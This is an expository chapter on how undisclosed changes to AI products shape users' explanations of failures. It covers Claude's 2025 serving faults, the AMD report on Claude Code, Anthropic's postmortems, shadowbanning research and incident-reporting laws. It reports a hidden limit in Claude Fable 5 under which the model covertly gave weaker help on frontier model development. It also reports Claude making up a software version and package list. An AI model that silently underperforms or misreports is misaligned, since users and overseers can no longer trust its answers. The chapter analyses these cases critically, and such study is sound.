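The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

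### Three serving faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse and less consistent answers. Some accused the company of deliberately lowering quality to save money on running the model, as Willison (2025) noted. They had some reason to suspect a shortage of computing power. InfoQ reports that Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged on LinkedIn that the company had capacity problems through much of July and August.

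Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three serving faults that overlapped. (A postmortem is an engineering team's account of what went wrong.)

| Fault | Symptom | Dates | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Weaker answers | Began August 5, fixed from September 4 | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
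| A faulty setting made very unlikely tokens look likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | August 25 to September 2 | Some requests to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| A software fault sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | Odd word choices | Began August 25 or 26, removed from September 4 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

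Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. By its account, users had noticed a real problem but were wrong to think it was deliberate. However, on August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread load across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. People who thought that quality varied from hour to hour may well have been right, but a policy of saving money at busy times would not explain why Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

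The faults also affected some users more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, while fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud service went to the wrong one. A developer who used Claude through Google could honestly report that nothing was wrong.

Users who did reach a wrong server were likely to return to it with their next message. This helps to explain why the problem could be obvious to them and nearly invisible in an average. Suppose that Claude succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and on 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. In the worst hour, its average success rate would be

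$$0.84 \times 80\% + 0.16 \times 60\% = 76.8\%$$

The average falls by 3.2 percentage points. If engineers gave an unchanged model two different sets of 500 equally hard tasks, they would see a gap at least that large about one time in five. In early August, with 0.8% of requests affected, the average would fall by less than 0.2 points. But a user whose requests kept going to a wrong server would see twice as many failures as usual.

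Anthropic gives further reasons why its tests missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may not detect it. The company had not been running its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing fault occurred. With the dropped-token fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

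Anthropic's privacy rules made the search harder because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not sent in as feedback. The company also had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not immediately link them to that day's routing change.

Anthropic's understanding of the problem changed as it investigated. On September 9, it reported on its status page that it had resolved two faults and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1 (*Model output quality*, 2025). In the same update, it denied degrading its models deliberately. Staff can know that nobody ordered a cut in quality before they know why quality fell, so a sincere denial that the drop was deliberate is not evidence that there was no drop.

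Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. It developed more sensitive tests, began running them on the live systems, and promised better tools for investigating what users report. It also removed the suspect code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the third fault in that model.

### The AMD report on Claude Code

In March 2026, developers complained that Claude Code ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes on long tasks. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed the best-known complaint on April 2 on Claude Code's page on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. Her collaborator Ben Vanik supplied the data and posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

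The report covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. They contain 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading or editing a file.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
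| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures measure the symptom. The theory about its cause was that Anthropic had cut how much Claude reasoned, varied the amount with server load, and then hidden the reasoning from users so that they could not notice.

Claude Code stopped showing the team Claude's reasoning between March 5 and 12. Each reasoning block still carried a signature, a string of characters that tended to be longer when the reasoning was longer. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. Based on this correlation, the report estimates that the typical reasoning block shrank 67%, from about 2,200 characters in the ten days ending February 8 to about 720 in late February.

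Claude wrote much of the report. Vanik introduced the text as "produced by claude based on my extensive data", and it ends with a note in which Claude asks for its ability to think to be restored. Some readers doubted a report written by the model that was supposedly failing, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's account of the dispute. A count of file reads doesn't depend on Claude's opinion of itself, so the objection applies less to the table than to the explanation. The report also counts how often Claude admitted to sloppy work after a correction, which is poor evidence because chatbots readily apologize, even for things they have not done.

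Several of the report's most striking figures have other problems:

- Requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341, while the number of user prompts barely changed. But the February logs show 5,608 prompts, and a prompt normally causes at least one request, so most of February's requests are probably missing from the count. The team had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to running ten or more.
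- A script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. Vanik wrote the script in response to these failures and added each phrase after a particular incident. The zero means little unless he also ran the finished script over the older logs.
- The word "simplest" became 642% more common in the user's prompts. Given the number of words in each period, this is a rise from about four uses to about 19.

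The comparison period is also a weak baseline. It lasted two weeks and contained roughly 1,200 edits, against about 15,000 in the 16 days from March 8. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so nobody could check whether those two weeks were typical. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so at least the first days of the "good" period came from an older model. The change in how Claude worked was large and probably real, but the logs don't show how much of it came from Anthropic's settings and how much from a new model and a much heavier workload.

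### Checking the theory against the dates

Anthropic later disclosed or confirmed several changes. The dates of the change to the display come from the AMD logs.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking became the default, so the model itself decides how long to reason | Users could switch it off |
| March 4 | The default effort setting, which guides how much the model reasons, went from high to medium | April 7 |
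| March 5 to 12 | Claude Code stopped showing reasoning by default | Users could turn summaries back on |
| March 26 | A bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions | April 10 |
| April 16 | A new line in the system prompt told Claude to write less | April 20 |

The AMD report found that reasoning had fallen by late February, before the effort change and the deletion bug, so neither can have caused the fall. Adaptive thinking and the new model both came early enough to have caused it. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, which is some evidence that adaptive thinking was the cause. But a larger fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, had come a week before adaptive thinking became the default.

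Hiding the reasoning can't have started the decline either, because the hiding began in March, after the decline was under way. The report emphasizes that someone independently noticed the decline on March 8, the day more than half of the reasoning blocks were hidden. But the effort setting had changed four days earlier, so the date can't show which change that person noticed. The dates also don't establish the motive for hiding the reasoning, since they fit an attempt at concealment and a routine display change equally well.

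The theory that reasoning varied with load has the least support. After the display change, Claude reasoned slightly more during Californian working hours than outside them (about 589 characters against 485), the opposite of what the theory predicts. The report acknowledges this but argues that reasoning had become more variable, because the typical signature in the best hour of the day was 8.8 times as long as in the worst, compared with 2.6 times before the change. But the best hour, 1 a.m., contained only 13 blocks, and the next best only 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

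The deletion bug may explain some failures in the last days of the data. Interruptions rose again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, between March 24 and April 1, and the bug made Claude forgetful from March 26. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about the bug at the time, so the report attributed these failures to reduced reasoning as well.

### Cherny's reply and five transcripts

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, replied on April 6. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and was meant to avoid the delay of producing summaries. He suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed its own logs.

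That could be a good objection to the March figures, though the signatures were meant to get around it. It does not explain the fall in late February, when the reasoning was still visible in the logs. Cherny offered two other changes as explanations for that fall, adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting, and told users how to undo both. By his own dates, only adaptive thinking was introduced early enough to explain it. If the visible text consisted of summaries, a change in how Anthropic produced them could also have shortened it.

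Some users had already tried the remedies. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had fixed Claude's tendency to take the easiest path. On Hacker News, the report's author wrote that the poor results came with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking off. If the team used those settings throughout, neither of Cherny's changes can explain its results, but the published figures don't show which settings each session used.

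Cherny asked dissatisfied users to send feedback from inside Claude Code and post the identifier it gave them. A user called JamesSwift posted five. Cherny read the transcripts and reported that every request had used high effort, so the default effort setting had not caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, including a software version and a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking gave some turns too little reasoning, and recommended switching it off while his colleagues investigated.

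This was the most specific finding of the dispute so far, and Cherny reached it within hours of his first reply. But it is limited, because the five conversations came from one unhappy user and Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning had gone well. One commenter said switching adaptive thinking off made a huge difference, but JamesSwift tried it and soon posted more failures.

Cherny had closed Laurenzo's complaint on GitHub, and several people asked why it was still closed when he had since said elsewhere that there might be a fault. Another commenter defended him, pointing out that he had seen new evidence between the two replies and that his team had not yet confirmed a fault. But developers who read only the GitHub page would have seen advice to change their settings and would not have learned that Anthropic was investigating the model's behaviour.

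Someone also asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, and he said he did not. By then, the deletion bug had been active for more than a week. He may have been telling the truth about what he knew, but a reader could easily have taken his answer as proof that no such change existed.

### The April 23 postmortem

In an explanation published on April 23, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes in the harness: the lower effort setting, the bug that deleted reasoning, and the instruction to write less. It said its API, which lets other software use the models directly, was unaffected.

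Anthropic's tests had shown that the medium effort setting gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits, and some users had complained that high effort made the program seem frozen. The company misjudged whether users would prefer better results or shorter waits. It announced the change to medium in a dialog box and later added notices about the setting, but most people stayed on medium. One developer on Hacker News learned of the change only after losing perhaps a day's work to poor output.

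The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but no longer had the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints from users who said they were reaching their usage limits too soon.

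Engineers took more than a week to find this bug. It had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and it affected only sessions left idle. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to how the program displayed reasoning also made it hard to reproduce. When Anthropic later reran automated review on the faulty code with all the relevant files, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

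The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic promised to run broad tests for every change to the system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, noted that about seven weeks had passed between the first change and Anthropic's account.

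The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so it leaves the fall in late February unexplained. Anthropic may have decided that adaptive thinking was working as intended, or that there was too little evidence to include it. The AMD data end on April 1, so the third change can't have affected them, and the second overlapped with only their last week. Much of the decline that Laurenzo and Vanik measured therefore began before any of the causes Anthropic accepted.

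### What outsiders could check

After the explanation, speculation continued that Anthropic was short of computing power, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. The company acknowledged that its infrastructure had been stretched at busy times, but repeated that it does not deliberately degrade its models.

The three changes partly support users' theory that Anthropic was trying to economize. Two of them, lower effort and shorter answers, reduce the computing that a request needs, and Anthropic designed the other to make returning to old sessions cheaper. But Anthropic also cited benefits to users, such as shorter waits, and the deletion bug wasted computing power. Even internal messages might not show how much each reason mattered.

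Outsiders could see that the default effort had changed and could compare versions of the program, but they had no way to see how much reasoning each request received on the servers, check that serving was unaffected, or test the claim that nobody had lowered quality on purpose. Statistical tests for a changed model would not reveal a motive. Similar doubts arose again in June 2026 over hidden limits in Claude Fable 5.

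Measurements by other companies were weaker evidence of a decline than they seemed. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That agrees with the complaints, but the single figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's models. The rates for two older Claude models were 51% and 50%. The tests suggest that Claude's code was less secure than OpenAI's, but they show almost no change over time.

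### What made complaints usable

The number of complaints was most useful in the GPT-4o case, where it helped OpenAI see that a recent update had gone wrong and the company could simply restore the old version. It was less useful to Anthropic. In 2025, complaints rose on the day of the routing change, but staff missed the connection. In March 2026, the company at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Each fault also affected different people at different times, so the complaints together looked like a general decline with no single cause.

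Logs can show when a change happened, especially if they record the disputed behavior directly. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes a second analysis, in which the developer Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests to find out why people were using up their limits so fast. Each record showed how long the system would keep text in temporary storage. For 33 days, this was always one hour. From March 6, the system began keeping some text for only five minutes, and soon it did so for most of it. An Anthropic employee defended the change as an optimization that saved money overall, and Cherny explained how the system chose between the two periods. The logs left little doubt that the change had happened, though people could still dispute whether it was harmful. The AMD logs recorded Claude's actions just as directly, but the team had to infer the cause.

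Engineers can test a reproducible example themselves. For the deletion bug, the essential detail was that the session had been idle for an hour. A developer's report that Claude became forgetful whenever she came back from lunch would have been more useful than a hundred reports saying only that it had become forgetful. In the April postmortem, Anthropic specifically credited people who had posted such examples or used its feedback command.

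A feedback identifier lets staff open a conversation and see what the user can't, such as the settings sent with each request and which turns had no reasoning. It also addresses the privacy problem of 2025, because the user has chosen to share the conversation. With JamesSwift's five identifiers, staff could rule out the effort setting as the cause of the problems in those sessions, which they could not have done from comments alone.

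Laurenzo filed her complaint under a pseudonym, but PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes how people connected the account to her through a LinkedIn post. Her position attracted press attention and made user error a less convincing explanation at a time when other developers were being told to write better prompts. It did not make her team's theory more accurate. JamesSwift, who had no public standing in the dispute, provided the evidence that changed Cherny's mind. He shared it in a discussion that the AMD report had started, after Cherny had joined and asked for identifiers.

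## What undisclosed changes do to users' explanations

Before Claude's users argued with Anthropic about what had changed, influencers had a similar argument with Instagram. They suspected the company of shadowbanning, which means hiding or demoting someone's posts without telling them. A shadowbanned influencer's followers could usually still see her posts, but other people would not find them through hashtag searches or the app's recommendations. She could miss out on new followers and lose income without knowing why.

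Kelley Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021) examines the dispute through interviews with 17 influencers and what people had written about it online. About half of the influencers thought shadowbanning was real, and some had looked for evidence. When one woman's posts suddenly got almost no response, although she was using the same hashtags as before, she opened a second account to search for them and often could not find them.

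Instagram denied in 2018 that shadowbanning existed. But it did hide recent posts under some hashtags, and it used software to limit posts that broke its rules. Cotter suggests that Instagram and influencers were partly disagreeing about what the word meant. Instagram meant what it had designed its software to do, while influencers meant the loss of audience they had seen.

Cotter calls the effect of such denials "black box gaslighting". Gaslighting means making people doubt their own perceptions. Users assume that a platform knows its own algorithms best, so a flat denial can make them doubt what they have observed. It also makes their criticism less credible to others. One influencer and her colleagues had suspected that reusing hashtags led to a ban. She dropped the idea, partly because of the denial. Others kept their theories and trusted Instagram less.

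The term suggests a deliberate trick, though Cotter acknowledges that nobody outside Instagram can know what the company intended. A user's shaken confidence is also weak evidence of such a trick. An influencer may lose her audience because her posts have become dull, and a truthful denial would then shake her confidence just as much as a false one. Cotter's criticism is strongest where a company denies the users' explanation and offers no other for what they saw. Companies have since become more open about reducing the reach of posts. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, notes that YouTube and Facebook acknowledge doing this to what they call "borderline content".

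### A cause that users cannot rule out

AI companies can also change a product without telling its users. A user who knows this has one more possible cause to consider for every bad answer, besides the model, the harness, the serving and her own wording. She can test her wording by rephrasing the request, but she has no comparable way to check whether the company weakened the answer on purpose, and deliberate weakening could explain any failure.

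### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, is an example of this problem. In its launch post, the company said a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). It promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs."

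Anthropic described a fourth limit only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's testing and safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage. Fable would give less effective help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train the largest models, without notice to the user. To do this, Anthropic might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

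Anthropic's reason was that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the people most willing to break them would ignore the ban.

A person who read only the launch post could reasonably have concluded that no notice meant no limit, but she would have been wrong about this fourth subject. She would at least have been unsure if nothing had been disclosed at all.

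Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours, after people found the passage in the system card. Critics objected to both the limit and the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, an objection that applies equally to a visible limit. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to serve its maker's goals.

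Within about two days, Anthropic apologized and announced that it would make the limit visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The company kept the limit itself. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### Why a tiny percentage did not reassure researchers

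A researcher can infer little about her own work from an average of 0.03%. If 0.1% of organizations sent all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would apply to 0.03/0.1, or 30%, of their requests. Organizations that build models probably send far more than average. If the affected organizations each sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%.

Suppose that Claude fails on 20% of ordinary requests and 60% of limited ones. These rates are invented, since Anthropic did not publish any. If the limit applies to a share $s$ of a researcher's requests, the chance that a bad answer came from a limited request is

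$$\frac{0.6s}{0.6s + 0.2(1-s)}$$

| Whose requests | Share limited | Chance that a bad answer came from a limited request |
|---|---|---|
| All users together | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| An affected organization with ten times the average traffic | 3% | 8.5% |
| An affected organization with average traffic | 30% | 56% |
| An unaffected organization | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who knew which row applied to her could judge her bad answers sensibly. She did not know, partly because the limit was hidden and partly because the boundary of "frontier model development" is unclear. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends in AI safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, and they were very reluctant to use Fable. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*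 that he could not trust the model in his own field. These are a few people's reactions in the first day, but they show how a limit can change the behaviour of people whose work may never trigger it.

The policy also made it harder to believe Anthropic's earlier denials, in its 2025 and 2026 postmortems, that it had deliberately lowered quality. Those denials may well be true, because they concerned lowering quality to save computing power, while the policy concerned restricting a subject. But users who had accepted them now knew that Anthropic was willing to weaken some answers without telling them.

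### What users learned from visible notices

The main argument for a visible limit is that it lets people attribute failures correctly. In the forum discussion under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one commenter described using Fable to examine possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine learning paper when a notice reported a switch to Opus 4.8. There was no failure to explain in this case, but the work was so good that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told.

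Other commenters knew that a filter had stopped them but had to guess why. One had asked about results on a psychological test and guessed that the filter treated psychometrics as a kind of biology. Another, whose question about debugging set off the cybersecurity filter, wondered whether it could detect frustration. The notices prompted people to theorize, as the seams in the Facebook feed had. Their theories were now about the filter rather than the model's ability, which is an improvement if the filter was the cause.

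Visible notices also help people report mistakes. Users often complained when Anthropic's earlier filters blocked harmless requests, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits those complaints with making the filters more precise. Nobody can report that a hidden limit has caught the wrong request. Anthropic could also widen such a limit without outsiders noticing, because they would see only a general decline.

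Hidden limits can also mislead the people who investigate complaints. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) discloses that early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures. A user who encountered such a failure would probably have reported it as a bug, and an engineer who did not know about the limit might have looked for a bug.

This evidence is a handful of comments, and users at first had little time to form a view of the new arrangement. They lost access to Fable on June 12 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

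### Whether secrecy makes a limit stronger

Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower than a visible one, so it catches fewer harmless requests and the company can release the model sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so the company has to spend time making it robust. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that a notice gives an attacker a clear signal after each attempt, whereas a slightly worse answer is hard to interpret.

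When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that the change might cause more false positives for users. Some people who would have had Fable's full help under the hidden limit would therefore get Opus 4.8 instead.

Commenters disagreed about whether secrecy would have worked against the people Anthropic was worried about. One compared it to shadowbanning and argued that a government or large company would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers, so the limit would mainly mislead ordinary people. Another doubted that someone who had never seen the model's full ability could easily recognize them. Neither had evidence from the limit itself, which was in place too briefly to show who was right.

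Secrecy also does harm that better engineering cannot remove. Anthropic could not notify only the people it flagged by mistake, because if it could identify them, it would not have flagged them. Hiding the limit from a competitor therefore also means hiding it from a safety researcher whose work looks similar.

Anthropic used visible limits for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous, which is odd if secrecy is so effective. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises this objection without resolving it. Time may be part of the answer, since Anthropic already had experience with visible filters for biology and chemistry. If so, secrecy helped it release Fable sooner, which is a weaker justification than if a visible limit could not have worked.

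### What labels, change logs and notices can do

Companies can disclose changes in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Disclosure | What it can tell a user | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version label | Which model wrote the answer | Whether the harness or serving changed under the same name |
| Change log | What the company changed, and when | Whether the change caused her problem, and faults nobody has found |
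| Visible fallback | That a limit affected this request | What set it off |

For example, a change log could have listed the update that caused the deletion bug in Claude Code, but not the bug itself, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

Who receives the information matters as well. Fable's own apps tell the user when another model has answered. When a request comes from another company's software built on Claude, Anthropic sends the reason for a refusal to that software, according to its revised system card. A bookkeeper using an invoicing app would learn the reason only if the app's developer chose to show her.

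OpenAI has tried both labeling answers with the model that wrote them and naming the model on request. In August 2025, it released GPT-5 with a router, software that chooses which model handles each request. Some users suspected deliberate deception, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI then let people hover over a button to see which model had written an answer, according to The Decoder. The next month, it began testing another router that temporarily moved sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. That helps only people who already suspect a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides".

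A label is also useless to someone who thinks it is false. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user claimed that the screen still showed "GPT-4o" after the company had switched the model to GPT-5. The post does not establish that this happened, but a user who believes it did has no reason to trust the next label. Similarly, Lambert welcomed Anthropic's reversal in a note added to his Interconnects article but did not think it fully restored trust.

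Instagram offers some evidence of what happens when a company begins to disclose a practice it had denied. In 2023 it began letting users check whether it had stopped recommending their posts or account to non-followers. *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing content, which Instagram often restricts. Asked whether the notices had improved their experience, 65% said no, 25% said maybe and 10% said yes. Most were glad at least to know that Instagram was restricting them, but found the reasons vague. Some felt worse once the notices confirmed what Instagram had denied for years, and thought the new openness was only for show. Many kept changing their posts and profiles to find out what would lift a restriction, usually without success.

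The survey is weak evidence about explanations. Because Are recruited people through her own Instagram account and a clothing brand's, those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. She also asked respondents about their experience, not whether their theories had become more accurate. A person can understand a restriction better and still be unhappy about it, as in Eslami's experiment with review-filtering software.

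A company could test its notices on volunteers. It could send some of their requests to a weaker model, tell half of those affected about the switch, and ask everyone what had caused each bad answer. Because the company would know which model had answered, it could count how often people were right. The test should also include ordinary mistakes by the stronger model, because users might take the absence of a notice as a sign that nothing had gone wrong. People in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment similarly relied more on an AI system when they saw no warning.

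## Reporting forms, incident databases and reporting laws

Users who report a bad answer often have to name its cause, even if they don't know it. Suppose the bookkeeper whose assistant left out March fills in a form that asks for the date, the model, the type of fault and a description. She knows the date and can see that a month is missing, but for the model she can give only the name of the product, which may pass her requests to several models. The fault types are "false information", "bias", "privacy" and "other", and she picks "false information" because the total was wrong. An engineer who searches the reports by category for dropped files will not find hers.

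Her report mixes observations with beliefs, and a reader can't easily tell which is which. Later counts of such reports by category or by model therefore partly reflect users' folk theories.

### How a case enters a public database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Submitters must supply a published source, such as a news article, a court filing or a social media post. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes what the editors do next.

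If the database already covers the event, editors add the source to the existing record. Otherwise they look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. They judge the causal role by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

The new record names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the people harmed and the systems involved. Editors must not guess the developer from the style of an output or from whose models are most popular. This rule stops editors from adding that kind of folk theory to the database, although the journalist who wrote the source may already have guessed the developer.

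Editors leave out wrong answers that nobody relied on. They also normally leave out "degraded performance" with no meaningful further effects, so most of what Claude's users complained about in 2025 and 2026 would not qualify. The bookkeeper's missing month would not count if she caught it. It might count if she filed a false tax return and was fined, but only if somebody published the story.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software runs the monitor. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each event's articles individually, and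 the event takes the most common label.

Another model writes the summary and assigns the type of harm and severity, based on three of the articles. The OECD does not verify what the articles report. Each entry therefore depends on a language model's reading of a journalist's account of what caused the harm. The OECD has been developing a form for direct submissions to supplement the news articles.

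### What press coverage leaves out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to reach a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The second filter depends directly on folk theories, because users who blame themselves for an AI failure are unlikely to tell a journalist about it.

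Reporters are also more likely to report some failures than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to overrepresent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people with the means to complain, and to miss slow harm spread across many people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of incidents in another collection, the AIAAIC repository, came from the United States. Some of that share may reflect where companies use AI most, so the figure alone doesn't measure reporting bias.

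A small group of volunteers also influences what the AI Incident Database contains. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named people sent 84%. Most submitted articles they happened to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn against using the number of articles attached to an incident as a measure of public interest. One submitter told them about ending searches for articles when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

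The totals also depend on how a database counts incidents. In 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event may create a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

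### A standard form for flaws

Researchers often find a flaw before it has harmed anyone, so they have no incident to report. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard way to disclose such flaws in general-purpose AI. They wanted companies to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. They also called for a way to pass reports to everyone affected, because models from different companies can share a flaw.

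Their form has fields for the system and its version, the session identifier, the time of the flaw, any other software involved, and a description that lets someone else reproduce the problem. Reporters also state which published policy or reasonable expectation the system violated. This is easier than identifying the cause, since a reporter can read a company's policies but can't see inside its model. Other fields, such as severity, how common the flaw is and whom it could affect, still require judgement.

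The proposal suits researchers better than ordinary users. A researcher who sends requests directly to a model usually knows its version, while the bookkeeper may not know that her invoicing app uses a model.

### Who has to report under the law

Three recent laws require some companies to report incidents to an authority.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
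| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
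| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The reporting deadlines in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act come from the version the EU adopted in 2024. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives no new date for it. But the Omnibus, which the National Law Review reports took effect on July 27, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, a category that includes software used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until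 then, providers probably have little or nothing to report under Article 73. Even afterwards, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

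The American laws concern rare and extreme events. SB 53 covers events such as injuries resulting from model theft or loss of control, and catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. Neither law would have required a report about the missing invoices or the faults in Claude Code.

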